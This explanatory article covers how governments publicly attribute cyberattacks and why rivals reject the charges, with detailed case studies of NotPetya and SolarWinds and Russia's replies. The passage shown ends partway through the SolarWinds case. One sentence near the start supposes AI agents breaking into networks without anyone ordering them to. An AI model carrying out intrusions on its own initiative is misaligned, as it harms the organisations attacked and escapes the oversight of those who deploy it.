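# Disputed cyber attribution between great powers, and what it suggests about AI-driven incidents

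## How governments decide who carried out a cyberattack, and why rivals can reject the answer

Cyber attribution means finding out who carried out a cyberattack. Investigators attempt it after most serious break-ins but keep most of the results private. In public attribution, a government or security company openly names the party it holds responsible. Over the past decade or so, the United States and its allies have repeatedly named Russia and China. The accused government almost always denies the charge, and it often responds that its accuser invented the evidence, carried out the attack itself, or conducts similar or worse attacks.

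No court or inspectorate can make two great powers open their files, though researchers and companies have drawn up plans for an international attribution body. The problem has grown since 2025, when AI agents (AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps) began to do most of the work in some intrusions. Investigators now also have to consider whether an agent broke in without anyone ordering it to.

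### Machines, people and states

Attributing a cyberattack can mean identifying the machines it came from, the people who used them, or the state or organisation that ordered or tolerated it. Lin illustrates the difference with an invented case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang, has hijacked her machine from Greece. The head of the gang is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer complained to him about something going on at the San Francisco site, but neither man mentioned hacking.

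Finding Karen's machine is routine. Investigators find its IP address in the victim's logs, subpoena the internet provider's records and go to her home with a warrant. To trace the next link, in Greece, they need help from the Greek police or have to hack it themselves. Showing that George was at the keyboard is harder, because somebody could have stolen his login. In Lin's story, the useful clue comes from a private Chinese forum that a US intelligence agency has infiltrated, where George asked about the facility's security eight days before the attack.

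The next question is which state to blame, if any. George was in Greece, holds a Chinese passport and works for Russian gangsters with a friend in the FSB. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China or Russia, and that without an agreed international rule the choice is a political judgment. He contrasts this with a missile fired from a warship, where by long convention a state answers for its armed forces. If its government blamed a rogue captain, it would have to prove that, for instance by handing over his orders and the ship's message traffic. It is still unclear how such conventions apply to hackers.

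A state can be responsible for a cyberattack to different degrees. The cyber-conflict scholar Jason Healey drew up a ten-step scale of state responsibility, which Egloff and Smeets (2021) adopt in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. At one end, a government helps to stop an attack by private hackers on its territory. Further along, it ignores them, encourages them, or gives them orders, and at the far end its own cyber forces work with outside hackers. Another step covers attacks by a state's own cyber forces acting outside its control. The less a government is involved in an operation, the more easily it can deny responsibility. It can therefore accept every technical finding in an accusation and still reject the conclusion that it was responsible.

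### The evidence, and what it costs to show it

Most investigations start from the traces intruders leave on the victim's network, some of which prove much more than others. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) examines these traces one by one.

Attackers need servers and domain names to send commands and collect stolen files. Setting these up takes time and money, so attackers tend to reuse them, and an address that turns up in two intrusions links the two. Reused code can also link attacks. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, shared modules that few outsiders could have obtained, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Shared code proves much less when anyone can get the tool. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) points out that Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, for example,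 turn up in the operations of several groups.

Investigators often use working hours as a clue. When US prosecutors charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies in 2014, part of the evidence was that the officers' control network was active during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunch, overnight and on weekends. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. A skilled attacker can also easily fake language settings and slang in the code. The choice of victims also narrows the list of suspects, since criminals want card numbers and intelligence services want files on strategy. One spying program exposed in 2014 searched for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", but more than one government would want those files.

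The best public evidence has usually come from hackers' mistakes. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to trace a hacker known as "cpyy" to a named man, then found the man's online photo album. A folder marked "office" showed a building, military hats and other details that matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army signals unit. All of this evidence came from open sources, so CrowdStrike could publish it in full.

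The WhisperGate attack, which struck Ukrainian government systems in January 2022, shows how far technical traces alone can take an investigation. The attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages on the websites they defaced. Security firms nonetheless linked the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but they disagreed about which unit was responsible. ESET's researchers named Sandworm, while a US indictment in 2024 named officers of Unit 29155. Adamov and Carlsson later ran the technical indicators through eight standard machine-learning classifiers. Five ranked Sandworm highest, and three ranked highest the group that researchers identify with Unit 29155. One classifier gave Sandworm a 92% probability, and another gave the same probability to the other group. The classifiers' agreement on Russia is not evidence of Russian involvement, because the only possible answers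 were groups that Adamov and Carlsson had labelled as Russian.

To find out who gave the order, investigators usually need evidence from outside the victim's network, such as intercepted calls and emails or information from a person on the inside. In the Moonlight Maze case of 1998, spies broke into the Pentagon, NASA and several American universities. The military investigators added intercepts and human sources to the computer logs. They also went back through overhead images of suspect buildings to look for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that this additional evidence let the investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Such evidence is a large part of why Rid and Buchanan think a state with strong intelligence services can do attribution better than any company.

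Intercepted calls and leaked documents are the hardest evidence to publish. Releasing internet addresses and malware samples does relatively little harm, and security agencies put them into technical advisories, which describe an intruder's methods so that others can find and remove the intruder. The intruder reads the advisory too and changes methods. Publishing an intercepted call does more damage because it alerts the speakers to stop using that line. Publishing a document that only six people saw may identify the one who leaked it. Exposing hackers can also harm allies, since Egloff and Smeets note that a friendly government's agency may be quietly following the same group.

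The evidence an accuser can show without harming its intelligence work is therefore mostly the kind that a competent forger could produce, and the evidence that would settle the matter is mostly secret. One exception came in April 2018, when Dutch officers caught four GRU men in a rented car beside the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, with a Wi-Fi antenna and other hacking equipment. Six months later the Dutch government showed the press their passports, their equipment and even a receipt for the taxi from a GRU barracks to the Moscow airport, but Russia still rejected the allegations. Egloff and Smeets judge that the Dutch and British services gave up little or no intelligence through this disclosure, and that a similar one would have been much harder had the Dutch learned of the plot through access to the GRU's computers.

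### Confidence levels

Intelligence services use standard terms to say how sure they are. American agencies follow a common directive that separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence, rated "high", "moderate" or "low", describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgment, and high confidence does not mean certainty. British agencies use a similar scale for likelihood, on which "almost certain" starts at about 95 percent and "highly likely" covers roughly 80 to 90 percent.

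When an agency says it has "high confidence", it matters a lot which claim it is describing. Rid and Buchanan observe that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from how a break-in worked to why it happened and who was responsible. An agency may have no doubt about which server was used but only moderate confidence about which ministry was behind it. Rid and Buchanan still favour hedged language, because analysts who admit what they do not know are easier to believe. That works on readers who already think the agency is honest, but a rival government can treat "high confidence" as the opinion of the accuser's analysts, based on files it cannot see.

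### What a public accusation is for

A government can have reason to accuse a rival that is certain to deny the attack. Egloff and Smeets list several aims of making an accusation, and most do not depend on the accused agreeing.

The simplest reason to name an attacker publicly is to warn victims. In 2020 Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA (the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and hacks targets abroad), explained why the agency had said the GRU was exploiting a particular software flaw. She said network administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix, and they move faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using a particular one.

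Governments also make accusations to prepare for other measures, since they can hardly condemn another state at the United Nations, or ask allies to join in sanctions, without saying what that state did. Joint accusations help build a coalition, but the diplomacy needed to arrange them takes time. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have a streamlined procedure for them. A more self-interested motive is that a celebrated case can help an agency defend its budget.

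Setting norms is a harder aim. A government that objects in public marks some conduct as unacceptable, and staying silent can look like consent. But the objection has to concern something the accuser does not do itself. Egloff and Smeets consider the affair in The Hague a poor choice for setting norms, because the NSA is known to have penetrated deep into United Nations networks. They think the public accusation made more sense as a way to disrupt the GRU.

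Publicly exposing hackers has a poor record as a deterrent. A Columbia University group studied nine hacking groups after outsiders exposed them, and concluded that if the aim was to deter similar behaviour, the disclosures "unequivocally failed". The disclosures did slow the hackers down. After the American firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after the report. An accuser can disrupt hackers, get networks patched and win statements from allies without persuading officials in Moscow or Beijing, so governments have had little reason to design their accusations to convince them.

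### How sure voters want their government to be

An accusing government has a better chance of persuading its own public, and several experiments have measured what that public wants. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler showed 2,025 Americans pairs of imaginary attacks on the United States and asked which course of action they preferred. The scenarios differed in the suspect, the certainty of the intelligence, the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. In a typical pair, there was a 70% certainty that China was responsible for one attack and a 40% certainty that Britain was responsible for the other, according to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024).

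Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, and the researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty. The threshold varied with the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more supportive of retaliation when the suspect was China than when it was Britain. Whether the suspect was a friend or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

*Responding to uncertainty* (Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, 2023) varied the certainty and speed of the attribution, as well as the weapon and the damage. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. It depended most on how covert the attack was, which the paper defines as how certain the attribution was and when it came. In later experiments with US military cadets, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) tested attacks that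 a state can disown because hackers or a proxy group carried them out. The cadets were more likely to want an escalatory response to these attacks than to open ones, but the responses they chose were milder.

All these respondents were American, and the experimenters told them how certain the attribution was. Still, the 60% threshold is far below the 95% certainty that "almost certainly" conveys. A Western government that uses its strongest phrase therefore probably meets the threshold of most of its own voters, at least where party loyalty does not interfere. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, found Americans polarised, particularly over the threat from Russia. The effect of the suspect's identity is less encouraging for accusers, because if Americans give an ally the benefit of the doubt, Russians and Chinese presumably give their own governments at least as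 much.

### Whether the accuser has to show proof

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a report about how states should behave online. They wrote that accusations that a state organised and carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough in itself to blame its government. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report, but it is not a treaty, and the experts did not say how much proof is enough or who should see it.

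Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to a cyberattack. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view in 2018. An accused government can reply that a charge is unsubstantiated if nobody can check it. The American legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr has argued that states should create a duty to publish enough evidence for outsiders to test their accusations, which implies that no such duty exists yet. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency" as good policy, while letting governments withhold some information.

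A state that accuses the wrong party takes some risk. International law allows a state to answer another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. If it takes them against the wrong target, it becomes responsible for a breach of its own. Many accusations never lead to countermeasures. They concern espionage, which international law largely does not address in peacetime, and the accuser seeks nothing that would require a court's approval.

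### How the same evidence can leave two governments apart

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why a rival might reasonably remain unconvinced even if a government publishes its evidence.

Suppose a piece of evidence is certain to turn up if the accused state is guilty, and has a 5% chance of turning up if it is innocent. The evidence is 20 times more likely if the state is guilty, so by Bayes' rule an observer who sees it should multiply the odds of guilt by 20. For an accuser who was 70% sure of guilt, odds of 7 to 3 become 140 to 3, or about 98%. For a sceptic who was 10% sure, odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, or about 69%. Both now think the accused state is probably guilty, though the accuser is still more confident.

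Now suppose the sceptic sees a 30% chance that the accuser would fabricate such evidence regardless of the truth. If the accused is innocent, the evidence can appear through forgery (30%) or honest coincidence (5% of the remaining 70%), for a total of 33.5%. The evidence is now only about three times as likely if the accused is guilty as if it is innocent, so the sceptic puts the chance of guilt at about 25%.

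| Observer | Belief in guilt before | Believed chance of fabrication | Belief in guilt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | 70% | 0% | 98% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0% | 69% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5% | 53% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 30% | 25% |

More evidence of the same kind would barely help. Even if better forensics ruled out an honest coincidence, the last sceptic's confidence in the accusation would rise only from 25% to 27%, because he would suspect forgery as much as before. Lowering that suspicion from 30% to 5% would raise his confidence above 50%. Evidence the accuser could not have made up, such as records held by a third party, would therefore persuade him more than a longer list of addresses.

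The sceptic in this example might be a neutral government, or an official in the accused state who was never told about the attack by its hackers. The accused state's leaders may already know whether it was responsible. Sukin and Hedgecock stress that being able to deny an act is different from leaving people uncertain about it, and states do deny things that nobody doubts. For example, the United States at first denied its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

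An outside observer therefore learns very little from a denial. If guilty and innocent states deny equally often, a denial provides no information. Even if innocent states always denied and guilty ones did so 19 times in 20, an observer who was 69% sure of a state's guilt would still be 68% sure after it denied the attack. To be stronger evidence of innocence, a denial would need to come with something that a guilty state would struggle to produce, like the orders and message traffic in Lin's warship case. An innocent state might also refuse to provide such evidence, since opening its intelligence service's servers to a rival could easily do it more harm than the accusation does.

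## NotPetya: a joint Western accusation and Russia's denial

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, destructive malware that researchers named NotPetya knocked out computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies, then spread around the world. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, and the United States, Britain and four other countries followed in February 2018. Sanctions and criminal charges came in 2020. The accusers released their evidence in stages over more than three years, so readers can check whether Russia's answers changed as the public evidence grew.

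### How the malware spread

*United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), the US Justice Department's indictment of six GRU officers, gives the most detailed public account. Prosecutors allege that the attackers first got into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine use to send tax information to the government, and planted hidden code in three of its routine updates, in April, May and June. The April version collected the registration numbers of the organisations that installed it, so the attackers could tell whose computers they had reached. On 27 June, between 12:14 and 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, they diverted traffic meant for M.E.Doc's update server to a machine they controlled in France. Computers that checked for an update during that time downloaded NotPetya.

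Once on a network, NotPetya stole login details and used them to copy itself to other machines. It could also break into vulnerable computers without a login, using the exploits EternalBlue and EternalRomance. By most accounts EternalBlue came from the NSA, but it had leaked before the attack, so its presence in the code did not point to any particular culprit. The American drug company Merck ran M.E.Doc on a server in Ukraine. It lost about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the appellate division of New Jersey's Superior Court.

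NotPetya looked like the work of criminals. It encrypted files, restarted the computer and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, much like an existing piece of ransomware called Petya. Petya's victims could get their files back by paying, but NotPetya's makers had no means of decrypting the files, so people who paid in the first few hours got nothing. This is fairly good evidence that the attackers were not after ransom, since news spreads quickly when payment does not work, but it does not show which state, if any, they worked for.

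The malware reached at least 64 countries. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. FedEx spent about $400 million repairing its subsidiary TNT Express. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. The Russian victims included the oil company Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and Home Credit bank.

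News reports often put the total cost at $10 billion, which CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives as the upper end of the estimates. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. It is an official's estimate, not a tally of known losses. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022). Adding the losses of FedEx and Maersk brings the sum to about $2.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the $10 billion. The rest would have to come from thousands of smaller victims, many of them Ukrainian, and from other large companies.

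### From Kyiv's accusation to the joint statements

The SBU, Ukraine's security service, accused Russia on 1 July. According to UNIAN's *SBU says Russian special services involved in large-scale cyber attack*, the SBU cited data, partly from antivirus companies, suggesting that the same hackers had attacked Ukraine's financial system, transport and energy facilities in December 2016. The SBU said this showed that Russian special services were involved. ESET had published a similar finding about the hackers a day earlier, according to Fortune's *Ukraine blames Russian security services for recent cyber attack* (2017). Other researchers could check ESET's comparison of the malware, but the link to the hackers implicated the Russian state only for readers who already believed that Russia was behind the December attacks.

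Ukraine's allies took more than seven months to join it in blaming Russia. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded with "high confidence" that the GRU created NotPetya. The Post was citing classified reports, so readers did not learn the grounds for that conclusion.

Britain accused Russia on 15 February, and the White House did the same within hours. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark had joined them by the end of that week, according to Segal (2018) in *Cyber Week in Review*, bringing the number of accusers to six. Their statements differed more than the word "joint" implies.

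Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical agency, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. Ministers then judged that the Kremlin was responsible, citing this "high confidence assessment and the broader context" in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Blaming the Kremlin was therefore openly a political judgment. The White House stated as fact that the Russian military had launched the attack as part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. Its statement, reprinted in The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?*, gives no confidence level.

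Canada was more cautious. CSE (2018), its signals intelligence agency, assessed that "actors in Russia" had developed NotPetya, wording that could also describe criminals acting without the government's knowledge. The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors" after taking advice from its own agencies and consulting the US and UK governments. In *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, the head of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, reported that its partners had attributed the attack to the Russian government. He said he supported them, but New Zealand made no finding of its own. He told reporters that the partners had "credible intelligence", according to RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018).

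These statements show which governments were willing to antagonize Russia, but they did not come from five separate investigations. New Zealand relied on what its partners had told it, so its agreement is weak evidence for anyone who suspects the United States and Britain of inventing the charge.

The governments also published almost no evidence. The British technical agency came closest when it said that "several indicators" showed a high level of planning, research and technical capability, as quoted in WiredGov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). It did not describe the indicators, and several states have capable hackers. The White House did not explain the "international consequences" it had promised. Asked about them, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House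 Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

### Sanctions and an indictment

The European Union condemned NotPetya in April 2018 but did not blame anyone for it until 30 July 2020, when it first used its new power to impose sanctions over cyberattacks. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) listed the GRU's Unit 74455, with its street address in Moscow, as responsible for NotPetya. In a few sentences of reasons, the Council stated that the hacking group Sandworm had carried out the attack. It added that the unit played "an active role" in Sandworm's activities and "can be linked to" the group, but did not explain how.

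The same list included the four GRU men whom Dutch officers had caught in The Hague, with their dates of birth and passport numbers, but it named no individual over NotPetya. The difference arose because Dutch officers had handled the four men's passports, while whoever launched NotPetya had never needed to leave Russia.

American prosecutors named individuals in the October indictment. They alleged that four officers of Unit 74455 (Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin) had written parts of NotPetya. They also charged two more men over other operations and attached photographs of all six. According to the indictment, Andrienko, Pliskin and Frolov began studying Ukraine's company registration numbers in about April 2017, and Detistov worked on the code that restarted infected computers and the code that erased logs to hinder investigators. It also alleges that Andrienko,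 Pliskin and others "celebrated" after the attack.

The investigators could not have learned about a celebration from a victim's server logs. They had presumably read the men's messages, got into their computers or talked to someone who knew them, but the prosecutors did not say which. An American indictment sets out what the government intends to prove and does not have to include the evidence. The Justice Department called the charges "merely accusations" in its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The evidence would come out at a trial, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

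In its announcement, the department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help, along with authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, Georgia, New Zealand and Britain, which offers a clue about the evidence. The companies' account records could have served as third-party evidence, but the prosecutors released none of them, and all four companies are American, so a sceptic in Moscow would be unlikely to consider them neutral.

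Prosecutors claimed that the same GRU unit had deliberately imitated the malware of the Lazarus Group, North Korea's state hackers, to mislead investigators. This allegation could help the defence, because if the GRU can imitate another state's malware, other intelligence services can imitate Russia's. Similarities between pieces of malware, which were most of what Ukraine and ESET had offered in 2017, are therefore weaker evidence than they first appeared.

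### Testing Russia's replies

Russia said from the start that its accusers had no proof. On 28 June 2017, the day after the attack, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that "groundless accusations" would solve nothing and that countries needed to cooperate against cybercrime, according to TASS, Russia's state news agency. In February 2018 he also called the British charge groundless and part of a campaign of hatred against Russia, according to TASS's *Kremlin slams 'Russophobic' allegations that pin NotPetya cyber attack on Russia* (2018). The Foreign Ministry spoke of "information warfare" and complained that Britain had given no specific facts, according to Business Standard's *Russia slams UK's 'groundless' cyber attack accusations*.

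The complaint was largely fair at that point. The governments had published little beyond their conclusions, although the UN experts had called in 2015 for accusations to be substantiated. Security companies had published more, but they could say much more about the malware than about who had ordered the attack.

Russia's complaint was much weaker by October 2020, because the indictment gave it specific facts to dispute, such as the unit's address, the dates of the tampered updates and the claim that Pliskin had been a team leader there until about June 2018. Peskov did not address any of these in his reported answer. He called the charges "rampant Russophobia" that had nothing to do with reality, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Dismisses Hacking Allegations as 'Russophobia'*. A government that really wanted details might have been expected to respond differently once it got some. But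 Russia could still truthfully say that it had seen allegations and not the records behind them.

The charge of Russophobia concerns the accusers' motives, and a hostile accuser can still be right. Motives do matter if the evidence might be invented. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists at the time, so its accusation does little to rule that out. The Trump White House's accusation does more. Axios described the White House as loath to criticise Russia under any circumstances, and such a government has little reason to make up a Russian attack.

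Within two days of the attack, some security researchers thought that the infections at Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom could mean Moscow was not responsible, according to Fortune's *Police suggest Petya ransomware attack was a distraction* (2017). TASS reported that when a journalist mentioned to Peskov that the virus had struck both Russia and Ukraine, he replied that the question itself showed Kyiv's accusations to be absurd.

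NotPetya did infect Russian companies, as the British government acknowledged in its accusation. The infections are weak evidence against Russian responsibility, because the malware spread through whatever connections it found, making Russian victims likely whoever launched the attack. The GRU would hardly have chosen Rosneft as a target, but the attackers did not pick each victim. Heritage Valley was infected through a link to another organisation's network, and a Russian company with a Ukrainian branch or business partner could have been infected in the same way.

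Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian companies would be among the victims 80% of the time if the GRU did it and 95% of the time if somebody else did. An observer who was 90% sure of Russia's guilt should then lower that estimate to 88%. The argument is slightly stronger if one thinks the GRU would have used the registration numbers it was collecting to spare Russian-owned firms. But Peskov had said on 28 June that there were "no serious glitches" in Russia, which suggests that the country had not suffered a major foreign attack.

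The Foreign Ministry also objected to the EU's sanctions on legal grounds. It told TASS that the EU was punishing a 2018 incident under rules it had adopted only in 2019, and that no law can be retroactive. The ministry was evidently referring to the incident in The Hague, but NotPetya happened even earlier. Whatever its legal merits, the objection has no bearing on who wrote the malware.

The ministry also said Russia had repeatedly invited the EU to a professional dialogue, and it proposed working out common rules through the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional security body. Moscow had offered Washington a cyber "reset" about two weeks before the charges were announced, and the American official in charge of national security prosecutions said the charges were a useful lens for evaluating that offer, according to SC Magazine's *U.S. indicts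 six Russian officers for NotPetya, Ukrainian blackouts, other attacks*. These offers concerned future conduct. An offer to investigate NotPetya jointly would have been much more revealing, because each side would have had to show the other some of its files.

### The insurance cases

NotPetya also led to two lawsuits in which large companies had a financial stake in who was to blame. Merck's property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its military or its agents. This gave its insurers a strong financial incentive to prove that Russia was responsible, and Merck a similar incentive to contest it.

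The insurers first cited the exclusion in March 2018, a month after the joint accusation. They hired the investigation firm Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had "very likely" orchestrated the attack. Merck disputed this. The case could have come closest to a neutral test of the evidence, because the insurers carried the burden of proof and Merck's lawyers could have cross-examined Kroll's analysts.

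In December 2021 the trial judge ruled that the exclusion covered only traditional forms of warfare, and that insurers who wanted to exclude cyberattacks should have rewritten their policies. The Appellate Division agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million of coverage was still in dispute. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting-software firm and its customers, whether a government or a private hacker was behind it. In a footnote, it noted that the two sides disagreed about who carried out the attack and that the trial court had not needed to decide. The remaining insurers appealed to New Jersey's Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, before it ruled.

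The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, which had denied a claim of about $100 million under a war exclusion. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the two settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms without a ruling on the exclusion. Neither lawsuit produced a judicial finding about Russia. Merck won on the meaning of a phrase, and Kroll's report went unexamined, so neither the victory nor the report is evidence of whether Russia was responsible. *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (K&L Gates, 2023) describes how insurers meanwhile began changing the phrase.

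### Russian conduct and allied unity afterwards

If the later charges are right, the accusations did not stop the GRU. American prosecutors allege that in April 2018, two months after the joint statements, Unit 74455 sent malicious emails to the chemical weapons watchdog and a British defence laboratory, which were both investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England. They also allege that the unit defaced about 15,000 Georgian websites in October 2019. The WhisperGate attack in Ukraine followed in January 2022.

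These attacks were much more contained than NotPetya, but the accusations may not explain why. Russia had its own reasons for caution, since NotPetya had also infected the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Allied governments became more united after 2018. That year Canada would not name the Russian state, and the EU as a whole blamed nobody in the spring. In 2020 the EU's members agreed unanimously to sanction a GRU unit, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber attacks*. In July 2026 Britain and the EU announced coordinated sanctions on the same day. The EU sanctioned nine people, including GRU officers, and four organisations, according to European Pravda's *EU exposes multi-year Russian cyber campaign, imposes sanctions on those responsible* (2026). It also accused Russia of using criminals, self-described hacktivists and private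 companies for its attacks.

Russia responded as it had in 2018. Peskov said the accusations "are never substantiated and we never hear any evidence", as quoted in AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks*.

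## SolarWinds: an espionage charge and Russia's replies

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion helps organisations manage their computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates and used it to spy on US government agencies and technology companies. The United States eventually blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The NotPetya attack had also reached its victims through software they trusted, but the SolarWinds hackers were after information. Russia could therefore argue, as it could not over NotPetya, that every major power does the same.

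### The tampered update

The hackers got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. They later planted the code, which researchers call Sunburst, in updates that about 18,000 customers downloaded. Sunburst checked each computer for security tools and waited 12 to 14 days before contacting the hackers' servers, according to the security company Kaspersky.

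The hackers then broke further into a small number of these networks. In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, by then a deputy national security adviser to President Biden, put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). That was roughly 0.6% of the organisations that had downloaded the update. Investigators assumed that the hackers could have taken any email or file on those networks. Many of the companies made technology that could give the hackers a way into other organisations.

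### From discovery to a named culprit

The American security firm FireEye uncovered the operation after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response*. Neuberger said the hackers had worked from inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private networks. FireEye published its findings on 13 December without linking the hackers to any known group. The security company DomainTools noted that, at first, the only substantive links to the SVR came from leaks to the press.

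On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia was "pretty clearly" responsible. According to an unnamed official cited in SecurityWeek's *Trump Downplays Russia in First Comments on Cyberattack*, White House officials had prepared a statement that day calling Russia "the main actor", but were told at the last minute to hold it back. The next day President Trump tweeted that he had been "fully briefed" and claimed, without giving evidence, that the media were exaggerating the hack and that China might be behind it.

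The FBI, the NSA and two other agencies contradicted him on 5 January. In CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), they attributed most or all of the intrusions to an actor "likely Russian in origin" and described an "intelligence gathering effort". "Likely" expresses much less confidence than "almost certainly". The phrase also did not name the Russian government, although criminals seldom gather intelligence on this scale.

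The Biden administration blamed the SVR with "high confidence" on 15 April (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2021). Britain's technical agency, the NCSC, considered it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible (*UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise*, 2021). Australia and the EU issued statements of support.

Washington expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission and sanctioned six technology companies that it accused of supporting hacking by Russian intelligence services. It also barred American financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from the Russian state. These measures were also a punishment for Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is hard to say how much of the penalty was for SolarWinds.

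American agencies published a technical advisory that day on the software flaws that SVR hackers exploit. It helped people defend their networks, but it did not show who broke into SolarWinds. Officials were more open about a weaker charge in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). They said they had only "low to moderate confidence" that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops, partly because the reports came from detainees. They did not tie any of the penalties to that charge. They did not explain why they had high confidence about the SVR.

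### How Trump's doubts affected the charge

Trump's tweet is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Sceptics could argue that a president with access to the intelligence had not accepted the conclusion. But he had also refused to blame Russia for earlier operations, including its interference in the 2016 election, and he might well have said the same thing whatever was in his briefings.

The agencies' statement is more credible because they had little to gain from it. Sebenius (2021) reported in *Intelligence officials blame Russia for major hack that targeted U.S. government* that they were working in a task force set up on Trump's behalf and contradicted his suggestion about China while he was still in office. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the charge to please the White House, though they could still have been mistaken.

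The dispute evidently delayed a formal accusation, but it probably does not explain the cautious wording. Four weeks after Biden took office, Neuberger was still saying "likely of Russian origin", and she said she would keep using that wording until the intelligence agencies finished their study. Biden had criticized Trump for not taking the hack seriously, so Biden's officials had no obvious political reason to understate Russia's role.

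On 24 December, Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said the real purpose of the charge might be to stop Biden from cooperating with Moscow, according to The Washington Times (2020). That might explain Pompeo's remarks, but it fits poorly with the Biden administration's later actions. If outgoing officials had made up the charge to constrain Biden, his administration could have dropped it, but it named a specific agency and expressed more confidence.

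### Kaspersky's comparison with an older tool

Some of the most useful public evidence came from Kaspersky, a company based in Moscow. On 11 January 2021 it reported that Sunburst resembled Kazuar, a spying program from about 2015. Kaspersky had seen Kazuar used alongside the tools of Turla, a hacking group that the United States has since linked to the FSB.

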